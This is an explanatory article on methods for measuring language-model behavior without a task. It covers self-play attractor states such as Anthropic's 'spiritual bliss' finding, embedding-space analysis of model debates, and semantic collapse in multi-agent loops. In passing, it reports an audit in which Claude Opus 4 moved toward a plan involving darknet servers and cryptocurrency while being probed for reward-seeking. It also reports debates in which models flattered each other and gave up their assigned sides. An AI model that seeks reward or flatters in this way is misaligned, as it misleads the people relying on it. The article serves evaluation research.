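# Measuring AI behavior in open-ended interactions without a task or a right answer

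## What is there to measure when a model has no task?

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing and then trains it further to respond as an assistant. People usually evaluate a model by giving it a task and checking the answer. But models also run without a task. Users ask them to write about anything at all, researchers connect one model to another, and some models post on a social network built for them. An *open-ended interaction* is an exchange or simulation in which the model has no assigned goal to score it against. Researchers study these interactions by tracking how the meaning of a conversation shifts, sorting the text by subject, having another model label it, or observing simulated societies over days or weeks.

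In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a system card (a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The card includes both ordinary tests and measurements of behavior without a task. One of the ordinary tests was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, whose items typically describe two people and ask which of them did something. Some passages contain enough information to answer, and for the rest the correct answer is that it can't be determined. When the passage contained enough information, Claude Mythos Preview was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. We can say that the newer model is worse on these items because the benchmark comes with *ground truth*, an independent record of the right answers.

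For the same card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of the model. In 55% of them, the copies ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. With Claude Opus 4.6, 57% had dwindled to an exchange of single emoji. Neither ending is right or wrong, and how a researcher describes the difference depends on what they decided to count.

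### Ways to leave a model without a task

The simplest method is to give a model an almost empty prompt and let it write. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, did this with several model families and found that they wrote about very different subjects. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. Much of the text broke down into repetition, and Llama's repetitive text included links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

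A free prompt can also come with tools. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models first wrote 20 essays each on any subject they liked. The researchers then placed each model in an empty computer environment with a command line and web access, gave it the same open invitation, and allowed it up to ten turns. There, the models often chose subjects such as the Mandelbrot set (a fractal), the Game of Life (a simulation of cells on a grid) and NASA missions.

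Two models can instead supply each other's prompts. Henry Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* explains how to set this up in about 300 lines of code. The program sends model A's reply to model B as if a human user had typed it, then sends B's reply back to A in the same way. Each model keeps its own history, in which it is the assistant and the other is the user. Zhang also points out that a model has to answer every message, even a goodbye, so the conversation goes on until the researcher stops it or provides a way to leave. The setup is called *self-play* when both sides are instances of the same model and *mixed-play* when they are different models.

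One reason to study such loops is that biases too small to notice in one output may grow with each step. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025) raises this concern in its study of text passed from one model to the next.

The largest set-ups put populations of agents, meaning models that can take actions through software, in a shared world such as a simulated town. A population has also formed outside the laboratory. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social site where AI agents write the posts. On February 1, 2026, the prominent posts included speculation that agents should treat Claude as a god, warnings about security flaws, and cryptocurrency scams. Moltbook is a poor experiment because nobody controls which models take part or what instructions their owners gave them.

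### The "spiritual bliss" observation

The case that drew wide attention to the subject appeared in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, in a chapter on model welfare (whether a model has interests that people ought to take into account). Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the interactions, the instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

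The card backs the description with counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. A selection:

| Word or emoji | Average uses per conversation | Share of conversations containing it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| love | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| 💫 (circling star) | 29.5 | 65.5% | 511 |
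| 🌀 (spiral) | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

The average of 15.0 spirals per conversation mostly reflects one transcript, which supplied 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals across 200 conversations. The count for "consciousness" is much more representative, because the word occurs in every conversation. But "every", "always" and "feel" are also among the card's top twelve words and occur in all or nearly all conversations, as they might in any long English dialogue. The table has no column for ordinary conversations of the same length, so readers cannot tell from it how unusual each count is. Even so, "eternal" and "dance" almost certainly occur more often here than in ordinary conversations.

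The researchers also report in the card that instances given an option to end the conversation used it after about seven turns. Those shorter conversations still contained the philosophy and the gratitude, but typically not the spiritual exchanges, the emoji or the silence. The final stage therefore seems to depend on the conversation being forced to continue. But the bliss state also appeared when the model had a specific job or role. In automated tests for misaligned behavior that assigned one, about 13% of interactions entered the state within 50 turns.

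The cause is still uncertain. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, relay one proposal that each instance returns its partner's warmth slightly intensified, and that this compounds over the turns. This fits the early exits, but other mechanisms would too. The finding also reached a general audience through the magazine Nautilus and *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish that the interviewer opened by reciting a line of spirals from the transcripts.

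### Other models, other endings

In February 2026, aryaj (a username), Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan extended the question to models from many developers, in the experiment that inspired Zhang's. They gave each model the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and let two copies talk for 30 turns. They repeated this with five opening prompts, all invitations like "Feel free to pursue whatever you want."

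The models drifted toward different end states, not all of them blissful. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted plans and protocols, then revised them through numbered versions. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast invented cosmic vocabulary, much of it in capitals. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness for several turns, agreed that they had reached a natural end, and exchanged blank messages. The authors judged that each model reached roughly the same end state across the five openings.

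They also tried to break the pattern. When given climbing as a subject, the GPT-5.2 copies began with grades and technique but ended up repeating two short sentences about how grades differ between gyms. In another trial, they forbade GPT-5.2 from designing frameworks, numbering its versions or writing code. The conversation began naturally enough, but by turn 22 the copies were again writing a branching decision procedure. Combining the ban with the climbing prompt worked better. The conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs, although it became minutely technical.

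Olmo, a family of open models whose developer publishes intermediate versions from training, had no single end state, and its endings changed as training proceeded. At one point in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from sample answers, every conversation ended up repeating the same messages word for word. Versions from the following stage, which trains on preferences between answers, produced programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, four of five conversations shrank to meditative one-line messages. Since the model family and the openings were the same throughout, training must account for a good part of the difference.

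Readers checked the published transcripts. One noticed that the Claude Opus 4.5 copies seemed to know at once that they were two AIs, although they would not have learned this from the stated instruction, and asked whether a different instruction had been used. The author answered the reader's other points but not this one. The same reader questioned a supposed end state in which a Claude instance revealed itself to be a human facilitator. That message began with a marker that opens the user's turn, so the model may have continued the text as if the conversation were over and a person were now writing. The author had seen this only once and had not run many conversations. Another reader found the five openings "vaguely hippie-ish" and suggested a clinical prompt for comparison. The author replied that the climbing trials had led to similar behavior and expected the prompt to have only a modest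 effect.

The objection about tone is still partly valid, because the climbing test covered only one model and all five openings offer much the same kind of freedom. The experiment establishes that end states differ between models, but it is weaker evidence of how often each model reaches its own end state.

Anthropic's April 2026 comparison is a better source for frequencies, with 200 conversations for each of its models, though it covers no other developer. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and in fewer than 5% with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onward. End states therefore depend on the model version and may disappear within a year.

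### Why developers want such measurements

A team can write a test for a behavior only after someone has thought of that behavior. Testers already know to look for help with making weapons, so they can request it and count the refusals. Anthropic called the bliss state unexpected, and probably nobody would have written a test for it in advance. In one of the audits where it appeared, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking, and Claude Opus 4 went from a plan involving darknet servers and cryptocurrency to Buddhist-sounding verse. Kwon and Zou argue more generally that prompts about a particular topic or task limit what a researcher can observe, and that safety monitoring requires observation across diverse settings. Ko and Geiping add that models increasingly work together with limited human oversight, which gives gradual drift more time to build up.

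Self-play has still not become a fixed part of safety reporting. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, list no section on it, though Anthropic may still be running the experiment. They do list an automated behavioral audit and a discussion of that audit's potential blind spots.

It is also unclear what an end state reveals about a model. One reader of the February experiment wondered whether it reflects a preference, for example whether GPT-5.2 likes engineering. Another objected that small local habits could produce the same end state, just as a person may finish a bowl of potato chips without wanting the last ones. Anthropic was unsure whether its models' signatures are personalities or only trained habits of style. These are questions of *construct validity*, which is whether a measure captures the property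 it is named after.

### The basic terms

A *run* is one complete conversation or simulation, and it is the unit a researcher can repeat. Two hundred runs of 30 turns contain thousands of messages, but each message depends on the earlier ones in its run, so for most purposes the researcher has 200 observations.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model computes the list and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Ko and Geiping use 384 numbers for each message, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose one message has the embedding (3, 4) and another has (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list, drawn as an arrow, has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives 0.96, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. *Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine, here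 0.04. It depends only on the arrows' directions, so a message at (6, 8) is at distance 0 from (3, 4). A message at (4, −3) is at distance 1 from (3, 4), and the largest possible distance is 2.

The embeddings of successive messages in a run form a *trajectory*. An *attractor* is a region of behavior where runs from different starting points repeatedly end up. Mathematicians use the word for the states toward which a system moves, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, and Ko and Geiping explicitly borrow it as an analogy. The analogy has limits. Every run ends somewhere, so one ending doesn't establish an attractor, and a conversation that the researcher stops at turn 30 might have left that region by turn 60.

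A *topic model* is a procedure that groups texts by subject without being given the subjects. An *LLM judge* is a language model that follows written instructions to label or score another model's behavior. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, a Llama model labeled the theme and tone of each essay, and later work used judges to label each phase of bliss dialogues. Anthropic combined grouping and labeling in its 2025 welfare chapter. A tool named Clio clustered real conversations in which Claude had expressed distress, and another Claude model wrote the descriptions. In one description, it wrote that the assistant "experienced significant distress", which was an interpretation, because the data could show only that the text expressed distress.

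### Three tests for any measure

With no answer key, a researcher needs other grounds for trusting a result. *Robustness* is the degree to which a finding holds up under reasonable changes to settings, which are any choices the researcher makes other than the thing being studied. How to count is one such choice. Anthropic's 2025 card reports that Claude Opus 4 turned to consciousness and related questions in at least 90% of interactions. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of unofficial notes on the April 2026 card, gives a figure of about 35% for consciousness in the same model, read roughly from a bar chart. Both figures may well be correct, because the earlier one covers any philosophical exploration of consciousness, self-awareness or existence, while the later one covers only runs in which consciousness was the dominant topic, with uncertainty and introspection counted separately.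 The prompts also differed somewhat.

*Reproducibility* is whether other people get the same result when they repeat a procedure, so they need to know exactly what the procedure was. Zhang ran Claude Sonnet 4 with the opening "Hello there" and no hint that the other party was a model. In the most striking run, the two copies argued over which of them was Claude. One gave way, took the part of the human user, and spent the rest of the conversation asking for advice on working from home. Anyone who did not know how the two openings differed would see this as a failed replication of Anthropic's 72% for consciousness with the same model.

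*Predictive validity* is whether a measure taken in a test forecasts behavior outside it. Anthropic's 2025 card allows a rough comparison between tests and real use. The company screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an early version of Claude Opus 4, and 1,787 showed signs of extreme happiness or joy. One cluster, recursive philosophical talk about consciousness, made up 3.87% of those, or about 70 conversations. The true number could be higher, because the screen looked for joy rather than the bliss state itself, and other clusters may have held similar material. Still, 70 in 250,000 is far below the rate of 90% or more when the same model family talked only to itself.

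## How is a conversation traced through embedding space?

Researchers found the end states described so far by reading transcripts, counting words or having a model name the dominant topic. Each of these methods requires choosing what to look for. With embeddings, a researcher can make that choice later. Each message becomes a position in embedding space, so the researcher can check whether conversations end up near each other before asking what they are about. Ko and Geiping did this for pairs of models in June 2026.

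### The debates

The models debated 20 subjects from the website ProCon.org, including zoos, the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon Go. A neutral message introduced each subject, and two models then discussed it for 20 turns. Both were instructed to contribute to an online discussion forum. One was also told that it "intrinsically" believed the case in favor, and the other was told the same about the case against.

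The main comparison covered seven models: GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Grok 4.1 from xAI, Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba, and Nemotron 3 Nano from Nvidia. Most are small and inexpensive. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared only in self-play, for ten turns, because of its cost.

Comparing mixed-play with self-play shows how far a different partner moves a model from where it ends up when talking to a copy of itself. Arguing an assigned side is a kind of task, even though nobody scores the debate, so Ko and Geiping also ran self-play in which both copies were "discussants" with no assigned side.

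### From messages to positions

An *encoder*, the model that computes embeddings, turned each message into 384 numbers. Messages about zoos resemble each other no matter which model writes them, so raw distances would largely reflect the subject. Ko and Geiping removed this effect by *centering*, which means subtracting the average of all the embeddings for a subject from each one. If the average zoo message were at (5, 2), a message at (6, 4) would move to (1, 2), which is how it differs from the average.

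Embeddings with 384 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so Ko and Geiping used *principal component analysis* to choose two axes for their plots. This method finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They computed these directions from the self-play messages and used the first two as axes. Their main measurements used all 384 dimensions.

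In the plots, the self-play trajectories start in a shared region and separate over the turns, with each model's trajectories moving toward their own area. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractor-like basins. Whether the name fits depends on how separate the areas are and whether runs converge on them.

### Do the models end up in separate regions?

The last message of a run is its *endpoint*. A model's *spread* is the average squared distance from its endpoints to their mean. Ko and Geiping define basin separation as follows:

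**basin separation = (average squared distance between the model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model) ÷ (the model's own spread)**

The scores run from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above one to mean that the nearest other model lies farther away than the model's own endpoints are spread. But the score can't fall below one. The average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their means. Dividing by the first group's spread therefore gives one plus a number that is never negative.

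Even identical groups pass this test. Suppose two models each have one endpoint at −1 and another at 1 on a line, so each has a spread of 1. The four squared distances between the groups are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the separation score is 2. Four of the eight models in the study score below 2.

The distance between group means is more informative and can be calculated from the published figures. Nemotron's endpoints typically lie about 0.61 from their mean, which is about 0.34 from the mean of its nearest neighbor, Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku's endpoints typically lie about 0.55 from their mean, and its nearest neighbor's mean is about 0.57 away. The regions are therefore broad compared with the gaps between them. They may still be distinguishable, because a group's spread can be divided among hundreds of directions while the gap between two means lies along one.

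A silhouette score gives better evidence. It compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and it ranges from −1 to 1. When Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model, the score in the two-dimensional projection was 0.066, and random relabeling almost never produced a score that high (p < 0.001). The models therefore differ, but their endpoints are only weakly grouped.

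Grouping by subject gave −0.032. Centering had already removed each subject's average, and with it most of what could have made a subject's endpoints cluster. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the model or the subject matters more in the original conversations, although it appears to support the claim in Ko and Geiping's conference abstract that the endpoints are specific to the model rather than to the topic.

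The word "attractor" also implies that runs that start differently converge. Ko and Geiping checked this by comparing the spread across subjects at the first and last turns. The spread fell by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen. It rose for the other five models, including by 51% for Nemotron and 159% for Claude Opus, so the term fits those five poorly in this sense.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) uses a stricter definition of an attractor, requiring successive outputs within a single run to stay close to each other and to a common center. A model's outputs settled into such a cluster when it repeatedly paraphrased its own text, but never settled when it was told to negate the text instead. The prompt can therefore determine whether there is an attractor, and Ko and Geiping's main debates all use nearly the same prompt.

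### How far does one model move another?

For one subject, let *a* and *b* be the self-play endpoints of models A and B. Let *a′* and *b′* be their endpoints after they have debated each other. Vertical bars mean length, and the dot is the multiply-and-add step from the cosine calculation. Ko and Geiping use four measures:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pair contraction | 1 − \|a′ − b′\| ÷ \|a − b\| | How much closer together the two models end up |
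| Partnerward pull on A | (a′ − a) · (b − a) ÷ \|b − a\|² | How far A moves along the line toward B's self-play endpoint |
| Dominance of A over B | pull on B − pull on A | Which model moves the other more |
| Off-axis drift of A | \|(a′ − a) − pull on A × (b − a)\| ÷ \|b − a\| | How far A moves at right angles to that line |

Suppose *a* is (0, 0), *b* is (4, 0), *a′* is (1, 1) and *b′* is (3.5, 0.5). The line from *a* to *b* is (4, 0), and its squared length is 16. Model A has moved by (1, 1), so its pull is (1 × 4 + 1 × 0) ÷ 16 = 0.25, a quarter of the way toward *b*. Model B has moved by (−0.5, 0.5), and the line from *b* back to *a* is (−4, 0), so its pull is 2 ÷ 16 = 0.125. A's dominance is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, which is negative because A moved further toward *b* than B moved toward *a*.

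The two models are now √(2.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.55 units apart instead of 4, a contraction of about 36%. A has also moved one unit upward, which the pull does not measure. A's off-axis drift is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, and B's is 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125.

In the real debates, contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairings. The two OpenAI models had the most contraction, at 68.0%, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended up slightly farther apart than in self-play (−1.3%). Grok and Qwen were paired twice, once in each order, so there are only 16 different pairs. The repeat is a small consistency check. Contraction was 9.0% and 11.7%, and Qwen was dominant both times, by 0.227 and 0.264.

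The averages for each model are as follows. The last column is a baseline that Ko and Geiping computed from self-play alone.

| Model | Partnerward pull | Off-axis drift | Baseline drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.679 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.650 |
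| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.748 |

Claude Haiku moved the least, and it was dominant over all five of its partners. The margin was clear over Nemotron (0.538), GPT-4o mini (0.507), Gemini Flash (0.484) and Grok (0.263), but over Qwen it was only 0.042, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

The evidence that GPT-4.1 nano is especially malleable is much weaker. It debated only GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same developer, so its pull of 0.665 may be specific to that pair.

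### What the pull leaves out

Off-axis drift is large, about 0.8 for most models. If the two self-play endpoints are one unit apart, a model with a pull of 0.5 and a drift of 0.8, both near the middle of the table, ends up √(0.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.94 units from each endpoint. It has moved halfway toward its partner along the line between the endpoints, but it is only 6% closer to the partner's endpoint.

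Ko and Geiping's comparison of two ways to calculate influence supports the same conclusion. A model's average influence on its partners was 0.36 when they projected movement onto the line between endpoints, as the pull does, and 0.12 when they used straight-line distance. Claude Haiku had the most influence by both methods, at 0.63 and 0.31. Gemini Flash's influence changed sign, from 0.15 to −0.09.

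Most of the drift in mixed conversations is no larger than the ordinary variation between subjects, so it doesn't show that these conversations go somewhere neither model would have gone in self-play. To compute the baseline in the table, Ko and Geiping replaced a model's mixed-play endpoint with one of its self-play endpoints on another subject, then calculated the drift again. The baseline averaged 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the actual debates. Gemini Flash exceeded its baseline by 0.190, but Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano fell below theirs.

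They report no such baseline for the pull, which also needs one. Suppose a model in self-play is equally likely to end at (0, 1) or (0, −1), the researcher records (0, 1) as the reference, and the other model's endpoint is (4, 0). If the model repeats its self-play and ends at (0, −1), the formula gives a pull of 2 ÷ 17, about 0.12, even though the other model had no part in it. If it ends at (0, 1) again, the pull is zero. The average pull is therefore positive even without any influence, and random variation generally has this effect in high-dimensional spaces.

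In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. The loops were not debates, so the rate doesn't apply to debates directly, but it shows why a single self-play run is an unreliable reference.

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the most and least movable models. Claude Haiku's self-play endpoints vary about four times as much across subjects as Gemini Flash's, yet its pull is only half as large. Dominance is also more reliable than pull because it subtracts one pull from the other, which cancels some of the upward bias. Haiku's resistance to its partners is therefore among the study's better-supported results.

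### What the positions correspond to

A position in 384 dimensions has no obvious meaning, so Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score the messages for traits such as agreement, flattery and rebuttal. How far to trust such labels is a separate question. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored highest for meta-commentary, meaning remarks about the conversation itself, with 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen was next with 0.116. Grok was the most argumentative, with the highest scores for rebuttal and negativity and the lowest for agreement. Nemotron combined forceful language with high agreement.

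To measure whether a trait spreads, the researchers subtracted a model's average score in self-play from its average score with a given partner. Claude Haiku's partners scored about 0.15 higher on meta-commentary with Haiku than in self-play. In a debate with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about banning cell phones, Haiku asked whether the two had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyze the conversation too.

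Gemini Flash Lite increased flattery in its partners the most, by 0.116, followed by Qwen and GPT-4o mini. A debate about school uniforms between Gemini and GPT-4o mini turned into compliments, with each model thanking the other for an inspiring commitment to students. These examples make the geometric result easier to believe, at least for Haiku, because it moved its partners most in embedding space and also changed what they wrote about.

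The models held to their assigned sides much less as the debates went on. Average agreement rose from 0.279 in the first few turns to 0.688 in the last few, while rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. The self-play endings also had much in common with those of unstructured conversations. GPT-4.1 nano produced near-identical paraphrases of one paragraph about responsible students. Claude Opus started with an ordinary debate but later wrote lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

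### Nearness is not agreement

Ko and Geiping measured opinions separately. After every turn, each model rated six statements about the subject from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the whole conversation in its context. These ratings are self-reports, so they might not match what the model wrote in the debate. The results were very similar when the models rated how correct each statement was instead of how much they agreed with it.

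When neither copy had an assigned side, Grok tended to support the proposals, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. In the mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved toward neutrality from either side. GPT sometimes began as an opponent and became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

Grok's trajectories as supporter and opponent came to resemble each other in embedding space, but its stances stayed apart. For the Gemini and GPT models, similar positions in embedding space did go together with softer stances. Someone who had only the embeddings would have seen the trajectories converge in both cases and might have called both consensus.

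General-purpose encoders mostly don't represent which side of a claim a text takes. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) used three encoders to find arguments for or against a given claim. With the best one, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Further training on stance reduced this to 2%, which shows that an embedding can represent stance.

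*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows how little negation can change a sentence's embedding. In one example, negating a long sentence about grant funding gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. That was closer than the 0.96 from adding the words "very well", which barely changed the meaning.

Distance between embeddings still carries some information about opinion. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that people on deliberation platforms were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings lay close to their own. But such statements may also share topic, wording, style or emotional tone, and cosine similarity alone doesn't separate these from opinion. Similarly, two models whose messages converge may have adopted each other's views or only each other's way of writing.

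### Without assigned sides

In the role-free version of the debates, trajectories again started together and separated by model. Ko and Geiping also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random word choices, and the runs returned to similar regions. Both checks support the view that the regions come from the models and not from the assignment to argue. However, the researchers show both results only as two-dimensional plots, without separation scores. Even in the role-free version, the models still had a subject and an instruction to offer well-reasoned opinions.

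*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) later applied the embedding method to self-play in which both copies had "complete freedom to explore any topic". The study covered seven models, with five conversations of 60 messages for each. For most models, the conversations started in one region and ended in another, with fairly similar paths between them. GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 took a different path in every run.

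GPT-4.1 nano also showed the largest pull in the debates. Because its self-play varies from run to run, using a single reference endpoint could have produced a spurious pull. The variability doesn't prove that this happened, since debates constrain a conversation more than an empty prompt does.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also had a Claude model assign each conversation to one of six phases, and they counted the last two, spiritual convergence and compression into symbols, as the bliss attractor. Four models reached it within the first half of the conversation: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Anthropic's April 2026 comparison had found no bliss endings in its models from the 4.5 generation onward. The two studies used different prompts and definitions of bliss, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but a rate of "bliss" is hard to interpret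 without its definition.

The plot's second axis separates the bliss runs from the others, but it also separates the models. In the later turns, model identity accounts for 72% of the variation along this axis. Nearly all the bliss runs come from four models, so it is hard to tell whether the axis reflects bliss or which model was writing.

### What the encoder can change

Ko and Geiping repeated the contraction analysis with a second encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces 768 numbers per message. The average contraction rose from 23.6% to about 26.5%. The two OpenAI models were still the closest pair, at 70.4%. Grok and Gemini Flash still moved apart, though by 13.4% instead of 1.3%. The general pattern held, but individual values shifted by several points or more.

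This second encoder belongs to the same family as the first, so agreement between them is a fairly weak test. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes a more demanding comparison, using three encoders that come from different developers and vary greatly in size. It ranks 703 pairs of language models by the similarity of their responses, once with each encoder. The rankings correlate at 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the choice among modern encoders seems to have little effect on which models look similar.

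Changing how text is represented can reverse a finding. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how far human and model writing drifts over time. With two sentence encoders, the human text drifted more in roughly 70% or more of matched comparisons. With TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, it drifted more in only about a quarter of them. These results may both be correct, because the encoders track meaning while TF-IDF tracks vocabulary, so a drift result is incomplete unless it names the representation used.

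Message length is another problem. Ko and Geiping describe their encoder only as a 384-dimensional model built with SBERT, a method for embedding sentences. Lopez-Sola and colleagues followed them, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a widely used encoder of that size. According to its model card, as quoted by the user luciancap001 in the discussion post *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, text beyond 256 word pieces (words or parts of words) is cut off by default. Lopez-Sola and colleagues capped the Claude models' messages at 400 tokens, a similar unit, and set no cap for the other models. Unless they changed the encoder's default, their measurement may have left out the ends of many messages.

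Even when an embedding model can take in the whole text, it represents that text as a single position. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that five embedding models represented a text less faithfully the more its sentences differed in meaning. The embedding of a debate message that concedes one point, attacks another and ends with a compliment will probably match none of these parts well.

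Encoders also tend to place all texts within a narrow cone of directions, so unrelated texts appear similar. Tacheny corrected for this by rescaling similarities to match human ratings, and argued that the main conclusions would have held without the correction because they depend only on how the similarities rank. This argument doesn't apply to Ko and Geiping's measures, contraction and pull, which are ratios of distances, so rescaling can change them even if the ranking stays the same.

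### What centering, projection and averaging can change

Centering doesn't change the mixed-play results. Contraction, pull, dominance and off-axis drift all use differences between messages on the same subject, and subtracting the same average from both messages leaves their difference unchanged. Centering does affect the separation and silhouette scores, the plots and the drift baseline, which all combine subjects. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had no subjects to separate, so they subtracted one average from everything. Distances in their plots therefore include differences in what the models chose to talk about, which Ko and Geiping had removed.

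Projecting to two dimensions has a much larger effect. Gemini Flash's spread across subjects shrank by 40% between the first turn and the last in the full space, but grew almost sixfold in the two-dimensional projection of the same messages. With the second encoder, spread shrank by about 27% on average in the full space and 47% in the projection. Claude Haiku's nearest neighbor also changes, from Gemini Flash in the full space to Claude Opus in the projection.

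These distortions are unsurprising given how much a plot omits. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, the first two components explain 8.7% and 7.4% of the variation, so a plot of them leaves out about 84%. Such a plot can suggest that models differ, but it can't show that their regions don't overlap, or that two conversations that meet in the plot are close in the full space.

Averaging endpoints across subjects before comparing models can also change the results. Suppose model A ends at 1 and model B at −1 on one subject, and they swap places on another. They are 2 units apart on both subjects, but averaging each model's endpoints first gives 0 for both, so the models appear to coincide. When Ko and Geiping averaged first in their data, mean contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0%, and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They therefore base their main claims on values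 calculated separately for each subject.

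## Do models that talk to each other run out of new things to say?

Ko and Geiping's debates lasted 20 turns, and each had a subject. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk without a subject for up to 1,000 rounds. They concluded that the agents' vocabulary keeps growing while the range of meanings narrows, which they call *semantic collapse*.

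### Three agents without a topic

The prompt gave each agent a name, listed the other agents, and included the sentence "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." The three agents were normally instances of the same model. In each round they acted in random order, writing up to 200 tokens at a time. A separate model checked whether each message was meant for the other agents. If it was, the program sent it to them for their reactions. Each agent also saw the most recent messages and some relevant older ones found by a search.

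The main experiment covered GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, with three runs of 1,000 rounds each. Kong and colleagues then varied the set-up, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. In total they tested 73 conditions and ten models.

### Five measures of diversity

The researchers divided each run into intervals of ten rounds and computed one embedding for all the text in an interval. They used five measures:

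| Measure | Calculation | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative vocabulary | Number of different words used so far | Whether new words keep appearing |
| Distance from the start | Cosine distance between an interval and the run's first interval | How far the run has moved |
| Step-to-step distance | Cosine distance between an interval and the one before it | How much the run is still moving |
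| Distance between runs | Average cosine distance between the same interval in different runs | Whether separate runs go to different places |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different meanings in a set of texts | How varied the content is at one stage |

The messages at (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. To compute their Vendi score, we put all the cosines in a square table, including each message's cosine of 1 with itself, and divide every entry by the number of messages. This gives 0.50 on the diagonal and 0.48 elsewhere. The table's eigenvalues, which describe how the messages are spread over independent directions, are 0.98 and 0.02. Their entropy is −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.098. The score is e^0.098 ≈ 1.10, so the pair counts as about 1.1 different messages. A pair would score 1 if its messages were identical and 2 if they were at right angles. Kong and colleagues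 divide the score by the number of messages, so that 1 is always the maximum.

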